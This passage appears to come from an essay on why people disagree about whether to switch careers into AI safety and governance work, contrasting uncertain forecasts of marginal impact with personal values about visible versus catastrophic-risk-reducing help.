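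The disagreement behind Levin's reversal is harder to resolve. How much one more researcher or policy official reduces the danger is in principle a factual question, but nobody can observe the answer. People have to rely on forecasts, so they could reasonably give opposite advice even if they agreed on every hiring statistic. A governance grantmaker told Zurek that feedback in policy work is so slow and weak that even advocates can't easily tell which of their actions helped.

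Other disagreements are about what matters. One of Bergal's readers asked why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. A reply mentioned two public health doctors who now do exceptional work on AI risk. That shows such people can succeed in the field, but not that they ought to leave their current work. Hiring data can't settle that question, because the answer depends on how a person weighs help they can see against a smaller chance of preventing something far worse.
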